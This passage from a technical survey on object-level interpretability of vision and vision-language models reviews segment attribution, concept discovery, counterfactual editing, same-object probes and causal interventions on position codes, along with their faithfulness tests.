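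These experiments show that much of the information about an object stays in the patches that cover it, as a faithful object-level explanation would require. But they only test where the information is. None of them takes an explanation of a particular answer and checks whether the change it predicts occurs.

### Unnatural inputs

A removal test can also fail because the altered input is unlike the model's training inputs. Singh and colleagues' language models always received seven slots during training. If a researcher deletes one or sets it to zero, the unfamiliar input may change the answer even if the missing object didn't matter.

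Schaumlöffel and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing each patch vector with the average over a large set of photographs. This keeps the values in their usual range, although an average of dogs, cars and trees may not resemble any real patch. Using an encoding from another photograph is more natural, but it may carry the wrong position, so that the new ball seems to overlap the dog. Researchers could also train a model with random objects missing, so that gaps are no longer unusual inputs, but they would then be explaining a different model.

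Hiding an irrelevant object in the same way is a useful control. If that changes the answer as much as hiding the relevant object does, the method of removal is probably causing the change. In the video experiment, hiding the irrelevant slot had little effect, which is some evidence that the method of removal was not the cause there.

Removing the object from the photograph itself avoids strange vectors but leaves a hole that software has to fill. A model may also report a ball based on context, for instance because a dog is looking at the place where one would be. Schaumlöffel and colleagues filled the holes with generated background. To ensure that the model was responding to the object, they kept only the cases in which it named the object in the original photograph but not in the edited one. The large effect they found therefore applies to cases selected for depending on the object, and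 may be smaller in ordinary photographs, where the model can infer the answer from context.

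## Can objects explain a model that was not built around them?

Most vision models in use have neither slots nor a table of objects. To explain such a model in terms of objects, a developer can outline the objects with separate software and measure how each one affects the model's answer. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it already groups image patches into objects.

### Measuring what each segment contributes

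*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM to divide a photograph into segments. It then computes each segment's Shapley value, which is the segment's average contribution to the predicted class's probability. The explanation shows the segments with the highest values and masks the rest.

With ResNet-50, this took more than 24 hours per image. Sun and colleagues therefore train a small surrogate model for each photograph:

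f′(b) = g(h(b))

The list b records which segments are visible. If the segments are the dog, the red ball and the blue ball, (1, 1, 0) stands for the photograph with the blue ball masked. The small network h turns this list into features, and g, which is ResNet-50's final layer and stays fixed, turns the features into probabilities. ResNet-50 processes a sample of masked photographs, and h is trained so that the surrogate reproduces the resulting probabilities. The surrogate then estimates the probabilities for the other combinations of segments. Producing an explanation this way takes about four minutes.

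The Shapley values describe the surrogate, so they are faithful to ResNet-50 only as far as the surrogate matches it. A photograph with few objects may not need a surrogate. A graphics card should be able to run ResNet-50 on every combination of ten segments in seconds, so the 24 hours probably reflect far more segments or samples.

Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. The insertion test starts with a blank image and reveals the segments from most to least important. The deletion test starts with the full image and removes them in the same order. Both tests measure the area under the curve of the class's probability, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion if the explanation is faithful.

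| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Any Concept | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.8 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 30.1 |

DeepLIFT scores parts of an image by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference image. Explain Any Concept did best on every test, but its lead on the deletion test was small. The other methods scored superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighbouring pixels. Revealing a whole train at once may raise the predicted probability faster than revealing pieces of it, whichever method ranked them.

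The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In a second experiment, the same method scored 12.5 on ImageNet deletion instead of 23.8, a much larger gap than that between the top three methods. In the same experiment, a linear surrogate scored 78.1 on ImageNet insertion in 36 seconds, compared with 81.8 in 245 seconds for the full version. Without ResNet-50's final layer, the score fell to 50.4.

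In the user study, six graduate students judged explanations for 200 images. Three students saw each image and chose the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and the majority chose Explain Any Concept for 137 of these and DeepLIFT, the next most popular method, for 13. Like OCEAN's survey, the study measured how clear the explanations were, not how faithful they were to the model.

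### Concepts shared by many photographs

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) uses SAM to explain a whole class instead of a single photograph. Its method, HU-MCD, segments 400 photographs of the class and encodes each segment with ResNet-50. Masks inside the network keep the blank area around a segment from counting as evidence. A clustering method then groups segments with similar features, so wheels from different cars might form one group. Each group defines a few directions in the network's feature space, and HU-MCD treats these directions together as one concept.

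The method splits the network's features into a part for each concept and a remainder. Because the final layer is linear, the class score is the sum of what these parts contribute, as with OCB's summed lists. If the remainder contributes a lot, the user can see that the concepts leave much of the score unexplained. But the sum would be just as exact if the directions representing the concepts were chosen at random, so it isn't evidence that the network treats these concepts as units.

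In one study, 41 participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and tried to match that region to one of five concepts, each illustrated with example segments. The earlier method ACE clusters superpixels, while MCD, the predecessor of HU-MCD, clusters positions in the network's feature map.

| Method | Correct matches (%) | Concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2 | 67.1 |
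| ACE | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| MCD | 31.2 | 50.3 |

Segments made the concepts easier to tell apart, though people still couldn't recognise about a third of HU-MCD's concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues tested faithfulness separately on 500 photographs from ten classes. Removing HU-MCD's concepts in order of importance reduced accuracy faster than removing the other methods' concepts. When they instead added concepts to a blank image, HU-MCD's lead over MCD was narrower. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) includes MCD in a broader comparison but leaves the row for HU-MCD blank.

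One concept HU-MCD found for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. A developer can use this concept's contribution to the score to see how much the classifier relies on hands as evidence for a frog.

### Changing one object until the decision flips

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the image that would have led to a different answer. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) produces such changes for street scenes using BlobGAN, an image generator that draws each scene from a set of 40 blobs. Five numbers give each blob's position, size, proportions and angle, and a vector describes its appearance. BlobGAN learns without object labels, but its blobs tend to correspond to things such as cars and road markings.

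OCTET first finds blobs that reproduce the photograph. It then searches for new positions pₖ and appearances aₖ that minimise

decision error + λ Σₖ (|pₖ − pₖ⁰| + |aₖ − aₖ⁰|)

Here pₖ⁰ and aₖ⁰ are the original values, and the decision error is low when the classifier gives the opposite answer. The penalty favours changing only a few blobs. A user can also restrict the search to one object or to appearance.

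Zemni and colleagues applied OCTET to a network that judges whether a car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. In one scene, the network judged that the car could turn left, and OCTET reversed that decision by moving a yellow car to the left or by adding a double line to the road. In another scene, the decision changed to "stop" when the car in front moved closer and its brake lights became clearer. It also changed when a different vehicle's brake lights came on, which the researchers had not expected.

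OCTET's user study tested whether people learned something true about the network. The network had a planted flaw that let a car on the left affect its decision about turning right. Forty participants saw photographs with the network's decisions, and half of them also saw OCTET's counterfactuals. Everyone then predicted the decisions for new photographs without any explanations. The group that had seen counterfactuals was right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the other group. When asked what they had understood, 65% of the counterfactual group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did. This is much better evidence of usefulness than a preference for one picture over another, although about a third of the people who saw counterfactuals still missed the flaw.

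### Whose objects are they?

SAM would outline a dog even if the classifier had no representation of dogs. If the classifier relied only on the texture of the fur, Explain Any Concept would still attribute the prediction to the dog, because masking the dog also removes the fur.

A classifier can also rely on the boundary between segments. If it responds to the edge where a boat meets the water, masking either one removes the edge. Shapley values would then divide the credit equally between the boat and the water, although the classifier has used neither as an object.

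OCTET makes a narrower claim, which concerns the classifier's behaviour and doesn't depend on its internal units. It can show that the decision changes when a car is moved, but BlobGAN redraws the entire picture, so the road or a shadow may change too. Even if the car's position matters, that doesn't show that the classifier represents the car separately from the road.

### Do ordinary transformers group patches by object?

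Researchers often use probes to look for a model's own object representations. A successful probe shows only that information about objects is present. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to intervene on it, for example by removing or swapping it.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Their best probe computes

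p = σ((W₁x) · (W₂y) + b)

where x and y are the vectors for the two patches, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ turns the score into a probability. The multiplication is essential. A linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two, so it fails for the same reason that a linear layer can't express exclusive-or: the total for a dog patch and a ball patch is always halfway between the totals for two dog patches and two ball patches.

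Always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs. The probe's accuracy was 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 82.9% with CLIP. It was only 76.3% with MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden patches. Grouping by object therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained.

Whether objects can explain a model also depends on the layer. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 on a picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. The middle layers separated the individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. An explanation based only on the final layer could miss the earlier distinction between individual cars.

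The evidence that DINOv2 uses this information is weaker. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the model's attention weights (0.16 and 0.20 in the two layers reported). When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each vector that the probe uses among the patches, the score for segmenting individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, even with retrained output layers. Replacing that part with the average for the true object raised the score to 37.0%. However, shuffling may also have destroyed other information in the same directions. The researchers state that they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks, and they didn't test visual reasoning.

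Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the average accuracy hides a strong effect of distance. For two patches of the same object, d patches apart, the probe's probability that they belong together roughly follows

P = a e^(−d/λ) + c

With DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. In another set of photographs, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches but 61.6% for those covering 64 or more. A large dog could therefore be split into several groups.

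The probe could also merge two dogs into one object. It was about 13 points worse at separating objects of the same class than objects of different classes, even after Singal accounted for size and distance. It also grouped parts with their wholes, such as a handle with its mug. Singal used only probes, so the results show only which information is present. The probe learned from hand-drawn object outlines, and a user would have to choose a threshold to turn its scores into separate objects.

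### Comparing two objects

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that transformers use object representations. They fine-tuned pretrained transformers to judge whether two simple shapes match in both colour and form. In a harder task, the models saw two pairs of shapes and judged whether both pairs had the same relation, either "same" or "different". Versions of CLIP and DINOv2 scored at least 97% on both tasks.

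In the early layers of CLIP, patches mostly attended to other patches of the same object. From about the sixth of its twelve layers, they attended more to other objects and the background. Lepori and colleagues then copied only the colour or only the shape information from an object in one image into an object in another. For example, if two squares differed only in colour, giving them the same colour inside the network should change its answer from "different" to "same". These swaps worked in the first few layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards.

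The harder task shows why a probe isn't enough. A probe could tell almost perfectly whether a pair was "same" or "different" from layer 5 to the end of the network. At layer 5, adding the direction for "different" to a matching pair reliably made the model treat the pair as different. Adding the direction for the relation the pair already had did little, as expected. In later layers, the probe still worked but the intervention mostly failed. The information was still present but no longer affected the answer in this way, so an explanation based on the last layers could describe the image correctly while misidentifying how the model computed its answer.

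The objects in these tests fit exactly into the patch grid, which made them easy to locate. Some other pretrained models, including the original DINO on the harder task, did not show the same two stages.

### Position as an index

Assouel and colleagues traced how the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B uses position to link an object's features. In their tests, one group of attention heads, mainly in layers 18 to 21, computes the position of the object in question. Another group, mainly in layers 21 to 27, uses that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape from the image.

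They tested the second step on images of four coloured shapes by exchanging the position codes of two objects. For positions A and B, they calculated the average difference D between the attention keys, the vectors that determine which patches a head attends to. They then changed the keys for a particular image:

new key at A = key at A + D  and  new key at B = key at B − D

Suppose an image shows a red circle at A and a blue square at B. If researchers exchange the model's position codes for A and B without changing the pixels, the model should say that the circle is blue. Exchanging the codes in layers 21 to 28 had the predicted effect in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the positions. It worked far less well in earlier layers or in all layers at once. This shows that the model uses the position codes, at least for simple shapes on a grid.

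The codes also help explain the model's errors. With 16 objects, the model correctly described the missing one 79% of the time when the objects looked distinct, but 59% of the time when many shared a colour or shape. Replacing its internal vector at layer 18 with the average vector for the same position in the distinct images raised accuracy to 70%. Blurred position information therefore caused about half of the drop in accuracy.

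Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, studied where five vision-language models get information about objects' positions. They found that it comes mainly from the vision encoder, with a smaller contribution from the language model, and that it isn't confined to the objects' own patches. Probes trained to read an object's place in a row from its patches also gave consistent answers for background patches, in strips aligned with the objects. Strengthening the position information across all the patches corrected up to 55% of the models' errors about spatial relations in COCO photographs, which suggests that the models also use this information outside simple test images.

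Some of the model's evidence for "the ball is left of the dog" may be in the patches that cover the lawn. An explanation that outlined only the ball would identify the right object but leave out part of what the model used. A test that replaced only the ball's patches might also leave information about its position in other patches, and so understate how much the model relied on the ball.

### Do explanations still require slots?

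Li and colleagues suggest that better training, or small changes to ordinary transformers, could fix binding failures without slots. Lepori and colleagues found some evidence for this. A transformer trained from scratch on their harder task scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. They then added one training objective that separated colour from shape and another that encouraged attention within objects before attention between them. Together, these raised accuracy to 94.1%, with 77.4% on new combinations of shape and colour. With either objective alone, accuracy stayed below 55%. But the researchers had to know which patches belonged to each object, and that information is much harder to get for photographs.

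Unless models are redesigned around objects, researchers have to find where each one stores object information and when it uses it. Both may change with training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that a model trained only on text matched items by their position in a list, while versions also trained on images matched them by content, even when the test contained only text. A readout that worked for one version could therefore give false explanations of a later one.

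Ordinary models also bind features to objects less reliably in the scenes where people most need an explanation. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a vision-language model described objects less accurately as more of them shared features. A readout could reveal such a mistake, but it might not recover separate objects.

Slots remove the need to search for object vectors, but they may not contain what their masks suggest. The slot models that Singh and colleagues tested had low grounded accuracy, so researchers still need to check what slots contain and what influence they have. The alternative is to use units that a model formed for itself, which take much more work to locate.

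A researcher could combine the existing methods on the photograph of the dog and the two balls. If Qwen2-VL-7B's answer for the color of the ball next to the dog was "red", the researcher could find the patches its retrieval heads attended to, group them with a same-object probe, and show the user the outline. Swapping the position codes of the red and blue balls should then change the answer to "blue". None of these studies applied the whole sequence to a photograph.
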